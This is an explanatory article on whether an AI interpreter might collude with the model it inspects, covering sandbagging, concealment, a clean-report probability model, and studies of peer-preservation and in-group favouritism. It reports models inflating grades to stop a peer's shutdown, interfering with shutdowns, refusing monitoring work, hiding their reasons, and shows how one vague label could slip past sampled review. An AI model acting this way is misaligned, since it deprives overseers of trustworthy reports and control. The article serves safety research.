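# Collusion risk when one AI model interprets another

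## Why is one AI model asked to interpret another, and when is it called untrusted?

In automated interpretability, one AI model, the interpreter, explains what happens inside another, the subject model. Developers use interpreters because a large model has far more internal structure than people can examine, and some of it bears on safety. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes Claude models whose internals showed signs that they suspected a safety test, though they never mentioned this in their answers. Collusion risk is the possibility that an interpreter acts in the subject model's interest against the people who rely on its report, for instance by leaving out a worrying finding. People had little reason to consider this risk when interpreters were weak, but some interpreters are now about as capable as their subject models, and some start out as copies of them.

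People interpreted models by hand at first, which was feasible because the networks were small. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers in the mid-2010s went through the neurons of language networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model takes in words and puts out words, but in between it works on long lists of numbers called activations. These change with every piece of text and hold whatever the model has worked out about the text so far, but a person can't tell what they mean by looking at them.

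A typical neuron, meaning one position in the model's list of activations, responds to several unrelated kinds of content, and any one kind of content is spread over many neurons that fire together. A feature is a direction in the activations (a particular mix of many neurons) that responds to a recognisable kind of content, such as computer code that opens and saves files. Because features share neurons in this way, researchers say they are "in superposition" (*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, 2026). A model can have many more features than neurons.

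To separate the features, researchers train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the subject model's activations. Each activation passes through a layer that is several times wider than the activation itself, and only a few units in that layer may be active at once. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used autoencoders in which fewer than 60 units were active at a time, and one of these autoencoders had about 131,000 units in all. With so few units active at once, the units tend to specialise, and researchers treat each one as a candidate feature.

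The autoencoder produces a numbered list of features without naming them. The list can show that feature 157 was active on a certain word and how strongly, but someone still has to find out what the feature responds to.

### How a model labels a feature

There are too many features for people to label by hand, so a model does the labelling. Suppose, for illustration, that a person can read the relevant texts and write a label in three minutes. One million features would then take 50,000 hours, or 25 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. That covers one autoencoder on one model, and the work starts again when the developer trains a new model. Paulo and colleagues call manual labelling at this scale infeasible, and they say a model can label a million features with their method for $200.

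The standard procedure dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to explain the neurons of the much older and smaller GPT-2. Class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out how it works:

1. The researchers run the subject model on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 on which the neuron fires most strongly. An explainer model sees these texts together with the activations and writes a short label for what the neuron responds to.
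2. A simulator model receives the label and some text, but not the activations. It predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each word.
3. The researchers compare the predicted activations with the real ones. The closer the match, the higher the explanation score.

The comparison is used because a good label should let someone who has never seen the neuron predict what it does. GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator. It labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and according to OpenAI's announcement of the same name, the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. Human labellers did better than GPT-4.

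Part of the trouble was that single neurons are poor targets for labeling, for the reason given above. Later in 2023 other researchers applied the procedure to the features of sparse autoencoders, and by 2024 Paulo and colleagues had an open pipeline that could process millions of them. In one of their examples, the explainer model was given snippets in which something returned to its former level, someone was forced to retreat and someone wanted to circle back. Its proposed explanation was that the feature responds to words for movement or change, often a return or a reversal. A scoring model then had to predict which of a new set of snippets would activate such a feature. This test is simpler than predicting a number for every word and takes less compute.

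Researchers have since changed how the explainer works as well. Some systems propose a label, test it against new evidence and revise it. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) skips the example texts. It inserts the feature's direction into a model's activations and trains that model to describe what the direction means.

### Three jobs, and what the reader sees of each

Labelling features is the oldest job an interpreter may have, and it gives the reader the least information. A reader who looks up a feature sees a phrase and perhaps a score. In the setup of Paulo and colleagues, the interpreter bases that phrase on 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawn from a sample of 10 million tokens. The reader can usually open some of these excerpts, but with a million labels, hardly anyone will do so for more than a few. The excerpts that the interpreter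 never received are even harder to reach.

Some things are also hard to see in any collection of excerpts. For example, when feature 157 in one of these autoencoders is active, the subject model produces words related to reputation, but the texts that activate the feature have no simple description. A label that describes only those texts misses what the feature does. Meng and colleagues list further faults that other researchers have found in such labels, including being too broad and failing to distinguish one feature from another.

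An interpretability agent is a model that uses tools to plan and run its own experiments on the subject model, then reports what it found. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced such an agent, along with a test made up of more than 2,000 small functions that resemble parts of a neural network. The researchers wrote the functions, so they knew the rule behind each one. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes a typical run. The agent tries "tree", "happiness" and "car" on an artificial neuron, sees the strongest response to "car", tries other vehicles, and concludes that the neuron responds to road transport and not to travel by air or sea. The true rule was ground transportation, so the agent's description was close but left unclear whether rail travel was included. The best agent of 2023 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately,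 often because it had sampled too little in the places where a function behaved irregularly.

The same group followed this with MAIA, an agent for image networks that could generate and edit pictures to test a guess. By 2026 researchers were using such agents to study circuits, groups of components inside a model that together carry out a task. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuit analyses that human researchers had already published. In each round the agent studied its latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component, and made 6,382 calls over the whole study. It ended each analysis with a concise description of what the component does and a brief summary of the main evidence.

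The reader of an agent's report sees the hypothesis that survived and the evidence the agent picked to support it. The report leaves out the hypotheses the agent dropped and the experiments it could have run but didn't. Someone can read the log, but reading thousands of tool calls is the sort of work the agent was meant to save.

An agent's report is hard to grade even when there are published answers to compare it with. The agent's descriptions agreed fairly well with the published ones, but Haklay and colleagues found signs that the model had memorised at least one of the published analyses and that it could guess others from superficial cues. A correct description may therefore depend little on the experiments listed under it. The experiments also did not clearly help, since a plain model that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass did about as well as the agent. The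 published answers had problems too. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

The newest job is to translate activations directly into prose. Some interpreters answer questions about an activation. The natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describe an activation without needing a question, and they are rewarded in training for descriptions from which a second model can rebuild it. They write several short paragraphs in ordinary English about what the subject model seems to be representing at a given word. This output is by far the most readable of the three jobs, but it is also the hardest to check against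 its source, because the source is a list of numbers that the reader can't understand.

Some of the errors are easy to catch. One description of a poem about a rabbit claimed that the text contained the words "Wearing my white jacket", which a reader can disprove by checking the text. False claims about the subject model's plans or suspicions can't be checked this way. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes rather than single claims, and look for support from other methods before they fully trust a finding.

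### Trusted and untrusted models

Nothing suggests that the errors so far were deliberate. But a capable interpreter could mislead on purpose, and researchers have a few terms for this possibility.

Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that the developers did not intend. A trusted model is one that people judge very unlikely to be scheming, usually because it is too weak to do it well. An untrusted model is capable enough that people cannot rule out scheming, though it may in fact be honest in every report it writes. Both terms describe only the risk of scheming, so a trusted interpreter can still be wrong most of the time.

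Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. Suppose an interpreter can recognise that a feature fires on texts about misleading a supervisor, but labels it "workplace conversations". The label is true but too broad. This is a common fault of automatic labels, so a reader can't tell from the label alone whether the interpreter could have done better. Sandbagging can also be selective. An interpreter could label 999,999 features as well as it can and make one label deliberately vague, and the average score over the million features would barely change.

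Collusion was not a pressing concern when GPT-4 was used to interpret GPT-2 in 2023, because GPT-2 was far too weak to scheme. It becomes a concern when the subject model is untrusted and the interpreter is equally capable. Natural language autoencoders create this situation by design, since the model that writes the description starts as a copy of the subject model and is then trained to act as a translator. If people cannot rule out hidden intent in the original, they have no obvious reason to rule it out in the copy.

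A weak interpreter is less useful than a capable one. OpenAI found that the average score of the labels rose with the capability of the explainer model. Atkinson and Feucht add that the gain was slow and that scores fell sharply as the subject model grew, so a weak interpreter is worst at explaining the models people most want to understand. Meng and colleagues trained interpreters of three sizes on 12,000 labelled features each. At a comparable depth in the network, the smallest (1 billion parameters) agreed with the reference label for about 15% of the test features, the middle one (4 billion) for 35% and the largest (27 billion) for 49%. This comparison isn't clean, because each interpreter explained features from a network of its own size and the reference labels were written by a model that looked at example texts, but the trend is consistent with OpenAI's result. There is also some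 reason to use a copy of the subject model as the interpreter, since Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, points to evidence that models explain their own computations better than outside models do.

The same ability makes failures harder to notice. A weak interpreter tends to fail visibly, by giving labels that are vague or plainly do not fit. A strong one can write a coherent account that agrees with all the evidence it cites, even when the account is wrong. Barez and colleagues warn that this apparent rigour leads researchers to overtrust automated explanations. Something similar happens without any intent to deceive. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that as natural language autoencoders are trained, their descriptions become more useful for predicting what the subject model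 will do but also contain more unsupported details. If a strong interpreter were scheming, it could also work out which claims a reviewer is likely to check, which a weak model could not do.

Human review is only a partial safeguard. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts check a random sample of the explanations, say 5%. For a million labels, at the three minutes per label assumed earlier, that takes 2,500 hours and leaves 950,000 labels unread. A random sample is a good way to estimate how often an interpreter is wrong in general, but 19 times out of 20 it would miss a single label that the interpreter had made vague on purpose.

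Barez and colleagues expect that a subject model would find it difficult to hide deception from a sufficiently capable agent with many tools. That seems right if the agent reports what it finds, but their survey also rates the robustness of automated interpretability to deception as "Low".

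## What counts as collusion, and what is a clean report worth?

A clean report is an interpreter's statement that it found nothing worrying. When a clean report is wrong, the interpreter either missed a problem or found it and left it out, and the reader can't tell which from the report alone. The table lists six ways an interpreter's report can be wrong, of which only the last three are deliberate.

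| How the report goes wrong | Needs intent? | Needs anything from the subject model? | Trace it might leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability: the interpreter misses the finding | No | No | Poor results on test cases with known answers |
| Invention: the interpreter supplies plausible detail that is false | No | No | Details that the source text contradicts |
| Correlated error: both models tend to make the same mistake | No | Only a shared background, such as the same training data | An unrelated interpreter finds what the related one missed |
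| Concealment by the interpreter alone | Yes | No | Results in the interpreter's log that its report omits |
| Tacit coordination: the models act in concert because each can predict the other | Yes | Yes, behaviour that helps the interpreter | No messages, and a pattern much like that of correlated error |
| Coordination by messages | Yes | Yes, it must send or receive messages | The messages, or a pattern across many of them |

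### Errors without intent

The simplest reason an interpreter fails is that it can't do the task. Most of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons scored poorly, and inability can explain that without any motive. Researchers can measure inability by testing the interpreter on cases where they already know the answer.

Even a good interpreter has trouble showing that something is absent. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that when a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's activations) gives two different readings, the activations behind them must differ, but that they may also differ when the readings are the same. For example, if a probe that responds to budgets gives the same reading whether the subject model is balancing a budget or planning to falsify one, nobody can rule out falsification from that reading. The result also applies to prose descriptions, since a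 few paragraphs of English leave out much of what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that activations rebuilt from their interpreters' descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, so the descriptions could have missed a worrying detail.

Invention is a different problem, in which the interpreter writes something specific and false. Researchers call this confabulation, a term from neuropsychology. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) explains that patients with certain brain lesions give confident, false reasons for what they did and believe them, so they aren't lying. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a text which stated that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the man's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The interpreter's description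 gave his full name as Kristopher Ellis and, a little later, as Tracy Ellzell. In four interpreters that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the assertions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Some of the unsupported ones could still be true of the subject model's computation, which the text doesn't show.

An invented account can hide a finding by replacing it with a harmless story, and explanation scores offer little protection against this. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), true accounts of an activation scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent account that differed only in one, two or four false claims, the true account scored higher just 56% to 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

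Correlated error can come from shared weights or training data. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect AI agents to produce misleading safety research even without deliberate sabotage. One reason they give is that developers train these agents on human approval, so the mistakes that survive training tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. An honest interpreter may therefore make errors that reviewers usually miss, and finding such an error doesn't show that the interpreter meant to hide anything.

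### Concealment with and without the subject model's help

People usually take collusion to involve at least two parties. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes it as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at someone else's expense, explicit if they communicate and tacit if they don't. This definition is reasonable for price-fixing, since one firm can't fix a market price alone if its competitors undercut it.

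An interpreter that acts in the subject model's interest counts as colluding here, even if the subject model does nothing. The developers extract the subject model's activations and give them to the interpreter, so the subject model may not know that the interpreter exists. But if the interpreter recognises a hidden objective and leaves it out of its report, people will deploy the subject model just as they would have if the two models had planned the omission together.

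This also limits what people can learn by watching for contact between the two models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that communication is the easiest kind of collusion to detect, and that developers should avoid training agents against that signal because the training would reward less visible forms. Even when the models do exchange messages, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) notes that each message can look fine and that only the overall pattern reveals the collusion.

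Collusion might also be detectable from the models' activations. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) tested probes for this on four open-weight models in staged scenarios. The probes separated colluding from honest cases perfectly on scenarios like those used in training, and did well above chance on scenarios with a different structure. It is less clear what the probes detected. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* therefore adds agents that receive the same instruction to collude but refuse it, since a probe that merely detects the instruction would flag them too. Even a probe that passed this test might not work on an interpreter that conceals something on its own, because it would have been built for groups of agents working together.

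Researchers can also test for hidden messages by rewriting the text that might carry them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders, in which an interpreter describes activations in text and a second model, trained together with it, rebuilds the activations from the description. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French. The second model could still rebuild the activations almost as well, so the descriptions probably carried little beyond their ordinary meaning. This is good evidence against hidden messages between the two models, but it is little help in detecting messages from a subject model to its interpreter.

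Tacit coordination lies somewhere between these cases. The subject model contributes, for instance by behaving in a way that makes an omission easier to defend, but it does so by predicting the interpreter, without communicating with it. Tacit coordination is hard to distinguish from correlated error. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that two systems' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, and two models with the same training have an obvious common cause.

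### What an interpreter needs in order to conceal

An interpreter that deliberately conceals a finding needs a motive, an understanding of what is at stake, the skill to hide the finding, and a low chance of being caught. The motive could be loyalty to a similar model or a goal the two models share. It could also be a wish to please. Barez and colleagues mention that models may adjust their explanations to what they think the user wants, and an interpreter that thinks the developers want good news might leave out bad news. That wouldn't be collusion, since the interpreter isn't acting for the subject model, but the reader would lose the same information.

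The interpreter must also recognise that it has something to hide. In Mahran's account, a model gives the same response to any two inputs it can't tell apart, so it can't conceal one and report the other. An interpreter that labels a feature from short excerpts may not know which model the feature belongs to or why anyone is asking. But the excerpts may be enough if they are all about misleading a supervisor. An interpreter that can spot a dangerous finding well enough to report it can usually spot it well enough to leave it out. An interpreter could also hide findings without recognising them by doing poor work on everything, but then it would do badly on test cases with known answers.

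How much skill an interpreter needs to collude depends on the job. When labeling a feature, it only needs to choose a phrase that is slightly too broad. An agent that runs thousands of experiments has a harder task, because its log may contain results that contradict its conclusion. In general, the interpreter has to write what an honest but less able interpreter would have written. Mahran proves that if it does this perfectly, nobody can tell the two apart from their answers alone.

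People can get around that limit by changing the interpreter instead of asking it more questions. Mahran describes experiments from 2025 in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. Honest models got worse as the noise grew, but models told to underperform often got better, apparently because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged their ability. The improvement was significant in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. This is encouraging, but an interpreter's work is much harder to grade than a benchmark question, and Tice and colleagues warn that the effect may be weaker on harder tasks.

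The last condition depends on what the interpreter expects. If people review only a small sample of labels, an interpreter that makes one label vague will probably escape notice, and even someone who reads that label may see nothing wrong. This condition makes concealment attractive but isn't necessary for it, since a reckless model might conceal a finding even when it is likely to be caught. An interpreter might also behave well in tests and conceal findings only when it thinks nobody is checking.

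### How much a clean report should reassure

A clean report is useful only if the interpreter would have found any problem and reported it. Accountants have long assessed human auditors in this way. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng quote DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach and reports it.

The same idea gives a simple calculation. It uses four numbers:

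- p is the chance, before anyone looks, that the subject model hides something.
- d is the chance that a willing interpreter, one that reports whatever it finds, would find it.
- f is the false-alarm rate, meaning how often the interpreter raises a concern about a subject model that hides nothing.
- c is the chance that the interpreter conceals, given that there is something to hide.

If the subject model hides something, the interpreter reports it with probability (1 − c)d, so the chance of a miss is 1 − (1 − c)d. If the subject model hides nothing, the interpreter issues a clean report with probability 1 − f. By Bayes' rule, the chance that something is hidden after a clean report is

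p[1 − (1 − c)d] / (p[1 − (1 − c)d] + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

If p = 0.10, d = 0.80 and f = 0.05, then out of 1,000 subject models, 100 hide something and 900 don't. The interpreter raises false alarms about 45 of the 900 and gives the other 855 a clean report. How many of the 100 it flags depends on c.

| Chance of concealment (c) | Clean reports on models that hide something | Clean reports on models that hide nothing | Chance that something is hidden after a clean report |
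|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 855 | 10.5% |

A clean report from a willing interpreter cuts the risk from 10% to 2.3%. If the interpreter always conceals, a clean report slightly raises the risk, because false alarms remove 45 harmless models from the group with clean reports, while every model that hides something stays in it. With these numbers, a clean report stops lowering the risk once c reaches about 0.94, where the interpreter flags harmless models as often as models that hide something.

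The calculation treats hiding as all or nothing, although a report might reveal part of a problem. It also assumes that nobody else checks the report, that the interpreter is as likely to conceal an obvious finding as an obscure one, and that a concealing interpreter raises as many false alarms as an honest one. The numbers are illustrative, and c is especially hard to estimate because a concealed finding and an honest miss produce the same report. The calculation accounts for inability and correlated error through d. Invention can lower d, and can also raise f when the interpreter invents something alarming.

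When c = 0.5, making the interpreter more skilful leaves most of the risk in place. Raising d from 0.80 to a perfect 1 lowers the risk after a clean report only from 6.6% to 5.5%, while cutting c to zero and keeping d at 0.80 lowers it to 2.3%.

Knowing that an interpreter is honest on average doesn't help much either. Suppose that 10% of interpreters are willing to conceal. If the interpreter has no connection to the subject model, its chance of concealing is 10% whatever the subject model is like, so c = 0.1 and a clean report leaves a risk of 3.2%. Now suppose the interpreter is a copy of the subject model and is willing to conceal in exactly the cases where the subject model has something to hide. Over many pairs of models, this interpreter is also willing to conceal only 10% of the time, but c = 1 and the risk is 10.5%. A general honesty test could give both interpreters the same score.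 The link between the two models' faults matters more than the interpreter's average honesty, because people need to know how the interpreter behaves when the subject model has something to hide.

The second case is an extreme, and a copy needn't behave like the original once developers have trained it for a new job. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that their interpreters may report honestly even if the subject model would not, because training rewards them for describing the activation as completely as possible. If that is right, c could be well below 1 for a copy. The argument is plausible, but they haven't shown that it holds for a model that schemes.

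More reports don't necessarily help either. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming, but all rest on the same unproven assumption. Someone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, and the same can happen with ten clean reports. If each interpreter decides independently whether to conceal, with c = 0.5, ten clean reports bring the risk down to about 0.1%. If all ten are copies of one model, and either all conceal or none do, the risk is 8.5%, compared with 6.6% after a single report. It is higher because ten concealing interpreters never raise an alarm about a model with something to hide, while ten honest ones would have a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm about a harmless model.

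## Would a model have any reason to shield the model it inspects?

An interpreter that could conceal a finding would still need a reason to do so. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which one model graded, managed or worked beside another. In several, models favoured the other model without being asked to. None of these experiments involved a model reading another model's activations, so they offer evidence about whether a motive exists but can't show how often interpreters conceal findings.

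### Grades that decide a shutdown

Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, put eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, in scenarios where another AI agent, the peer, faced shutdown. The models learned of their past dealings with the peer but were not instructed to protect it. All eight protected it in some way. Some of their actions, such as interfering with the shutdown, have no counterpart in an interpreter's work. Giving the peer a better grade than it had earned is much closer to falsely reporting that an inspected model has no problems.

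*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, describes two grading tasks. In one, the model summarises a year of financial data and assigns a grade from A to C under company guidelines. The data shows steady losses, so the honest grade is C, and a C means the peer is shut down. In the other, the model scores 20 of the peer's outputs, which the researchers designed to fail, against a benchmark. If the score is below the threshold, the peer is retired. The second task covered factual questions, word associations and harmless stand-ins for harmful content. Since the honest result is always a fail, a pass is either a grading mistake or a favour to the peer. The published rates subtract a baseline, which should remove most of the mistakes.

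Potter and colleagues gave the model a company file or a memory summary showing how well it had worked with the peer. The trust score was 9.5 out of 10 for a good collaborator, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. They found that models protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, and protected cooperative ones more, with rates of up to 99%. The 99% is a maximum over several models and kinds of behaviour, so it isn't the usual rate of inflated grades.

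The replication covered five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. The models again graded in the peer's favour whatever the relationship, and more so when it was good. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got new values when they reran Gemini 3 Flash in their unchanged setup, possibly because Google had altered the model in the meantime. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size for any one model.

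Some of the models seem to have been aware that their behaviour conflicted with their instructions. In the replication, a classifier checked the written reasoning of two Kimi models for signs of this awareness. In 99% of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts with misaligned behaviour, the reasoning contained an acknowledgement of the conflict followed by a justification for going ahead. The published examples come from a task other than grading, so this may not hold for inflated grades.

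Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, ran a separate test on four models, with more mixed results. Some models overrode the shutdown decision, some refused the task on principle, and some complied fully. Yang also found that models protected themselves more often when a peer was part of the situation. The rate rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Such a large change from one added piece of context suggests that a model's behaviour in one setup is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. It also suggests that an interpreter that started as a copy of the subject model might treat a bad report on the subject as a bad report on itself.

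### Regard for other models, and for relatives

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked at milder situations than shutdown, such as sharing a computing queue too small for two agents, or managing a subagent that had received insulting comments on its code. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others for their own sake. They tested five models in seven settings and counted how often each one comforted, helped or protected the other model. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 38% of the time on average, and the other four 27% to 32% of the time.

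This kind of regard could give a model a reason to object to interpretability itself. Cassel and colleagues cite earlier work that lists surveillance and modification as possible harms to AI systems, if AI systems can be harmed. Interpretability is a form of surveillance, and developers may modify a model because of what they find. A model that took these harms seriously could have reason to shield another model from both.

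Claude Opus 4.8 showed regard 48% of the time when the other model was also a Claude model and 36% of the time when it wasn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro also favoured its own family, while Grok 4.3 treated Grok models worse than others. Claude's 12-point gap is large enough to matter, but most of its regard didn't depend on family. The gap appeared in five of the seven settings, but in one of those five, the monitor setting, it vanished when the researchers repeated the test. The monitor setting is the most like an inspection, because Claude reviewed a conversation between two agents and could step in.

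The researchers then varied an agent's name separately from its real model, and asked Claude to decide whether to give the agent resources. Claude did so 51% of the time when the agent was GPT-5.5 under the name Opus 4.8, but only 15% when it was Opus 4.8 under the name GPT-5.5. Across all the combinations, the name had a clear effect and the real model did not. So in this test Claude favoured agents it believed to be related models, and nothing suggests that it recognised them by their behaviour.

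Claude seldom gave the name as its reason. It cited efficiency in 76% of the sessions where it shared resources with an agent called Claude, and the need to focus on its own task in 87% of those where it kept them from an agent with another name. Across all seven settings, when the other model was a Claude model, Claude admitted that this influenced it about 10% of the time and didn't mention it at all 71% of the time. The researchers saw only summaries of its reasoning, so it may have considered the name more often than these figures show. Still, an interpreter with a similar bias could leave out a finding and give a plausible reason, such as weak evidence, and the reader would have no cause to suspect bias.

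In one setting, the model had to build experiments on another model, which resembles the work of an interpretability agent. The experiments could be unpleasant for the subject, such as a coding task that no answer could pass. Claude voiced concern about the subject's welfare in 45% of cases and took a protective step in 56%. It might add a way for the subject to give up, or end the run if signs of distress stayed high. Such steps can change the results, since a run that ends early records less of the distress that the user wanted to study. The steps weren't secret, and the researchers saw no covert sabotage, but averaged over the five models, 38% of the steps came without a stated reason. Claude gave a reason for nearly all of its own.

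Three further results help to show when such regard might affect an interpreter:

- Claude's concern rose with the size of the subject model. Across 66 open models, the rank correlation between concern and size was 0.86. The largest models are also the ones people most need to inspect.
- Purpose mattered. Models took protective steps in 3% of cases when the experiment measured cheating on tests, and in 43% when the user was only curious to see a model in distress. An interpreter might therefore cooperate more readily with an inspection that has a clear safety purpose.
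- Claude weighed the cost. In one version of the monitor setting, stepping in for an agent meant leaving other conversations unreviewed. In the three conversations out of six where this made a difference, Claude always stepped in when the cost was low and did so less often as it rose. An interpreter usually gives up very little by leaving a sentence out of a report.

### Grading one's own text

Research on models that favour their own text is older than research on regard. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models acting as judges can recognise and favour their own text. This preference could be fair if that text were better. But Cassel and colleagues describe 2025 work by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who used expert ratings to control for quality and still found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text and text from other models in their families.

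Newer Claude models show less favouritism towards Claude on at least one test. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the company's account of how it tested the model), describes an experiment that checked whether Claude models rated transcripts higher when told that Claude had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism and Sonnet 4.6 showed less. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the difference was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

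The 0.2-point bias is an average, which can hide selective favours as well as selective sandbagging. If the judge added 0.2 points to every transcript, it would do little harm, because a verdict could change only when the fair rating was already within 0.2 points of the threshold. But a judge that added four points to the worst transcript in 20 and rated the rest fairly would have the same average bias.

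A model can also rate text fairly and still favour its relatives when something else is at stake. Opus 4.8, which is later than Opus 4.6, gave an agent more than three times as many chances at resources when the agent had the right name. The two tests differ too much for this to show a decline. Conversely, a judge can overrate its own text because it prefers the style, without trying to protect the model that wrote it.

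### Models that refused openly

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest the opposite. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and was asked to monitor, change or improve a subject model. For instance, it might choose a monitor for the subject model's traffic or prepare training data to make the subject model less inclined to preserve itself. In every scenario the assistant could quietly do poor work, which would usually leave the subject model less changed or closer to the assistant's own values.

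The researchers found no sabotage. A grading model flagged a small share of the runs, but people who read a sample of these judged every run in it to be a false alarm. In most, the assistant had made a weaker choice and given a reasonable justification for it.

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help, sometimes on the ground that a model's self-preservation can be valid and worth keeping. Overall, it made no difference whether the subject model was the assistant itself or another model. So these models sometimes sided with another model, but they told the user. A refusal is inconvenient, but it is less misleading than a false clean report because the reader knows that the inspection hasn't happened.

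These results conflict less with those of Potter and colleagues than they seem to. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also often refused to continue in the grading scenarios because they considered the peer's shutdown unethical. The two sets of scenarios also put different pressures on the models. Potter and colleagues gave the model a history with a particular peer and had it assign a grade that would lead to that peer's shutdown, while the institute's scenarios mostly concerned the aims of a research project.

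The institute's result is less reassuring if the models suspected they were being tested. Without extended reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 26.5% of cases that it might be in a test, and Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7%. With extended reasoning, the rates were 36.3% and 17.1%. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, which their tests wouldn't reveal. The human check also has limits. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that people mostly failed to tell sabotaged research from honest research.

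Shenoy and colleagues accept that current models don't appear to sabotage research on their own, citing a 2026 study by Kirk and others. They add that some models have shown signs of secretly underperforming. Anthropic has also published a staged case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with research on another model. According to Cassel and colleagues, the researchers had written the start of Gemini's reply, which expressed concerns about welfare.

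### Loyalty, leniency or role-play

A model might spare another without being loyal to it, because it recognises the scenario as fiction and plays the part the story seems to call for. AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* relays this criticism of the shutdown experiments, along with Potter's reply: "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation." The experiments do resemble a story, with a trusted colleague, a harsh rule and a file that happens to mention both.

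Role-play is less convincing as an explanation for all of the evidence. In the tests by Cassel and colleagues, models mentioned a possible evaluation in fewer than 1% of transcripts, although they may have suspected one more often. Outside the staged tests of regard, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, and the research organisation METR concluded that agents had joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers". Cassel and colleagues caution that the agents may have seen the whole group as one larger self, in which case they weren't showing regard for others.

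A general reluctance to cause harm explains more of the grading results than loyalty to other AIs does. The replication in *Peer Preservation in LLMs* kept the relationship history the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rates of lenient grading did not differ significantly between humans and AI peers. The models appear to have been lenient toward anyone who would suffer from a bad grade. This is good news insofar as it fits poorly with the idea that AI systems protect their own kind.

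Cassel and colleagues call what they measured "apparent welfare regard" because the same behaviour could come from an aversion to text that sounds distressed, from human norms of politeness, or from helpfulness training that carries over to other agents. They also say their work doesn't establish how far such regard enables collusion.

An omission does the same damage to someone who relies on a clean report whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If interpreters mainly protect models from their own family, an interpreter from another family should be safer. If they are lenient toward every model, switching families won't help, and it would be better not to tell the interpreter what will happen after a bad report. There is some evidence for both explanations. The human comparison points to general leniency in grading, and the experiment with names shows a family effect in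 sharing resources.

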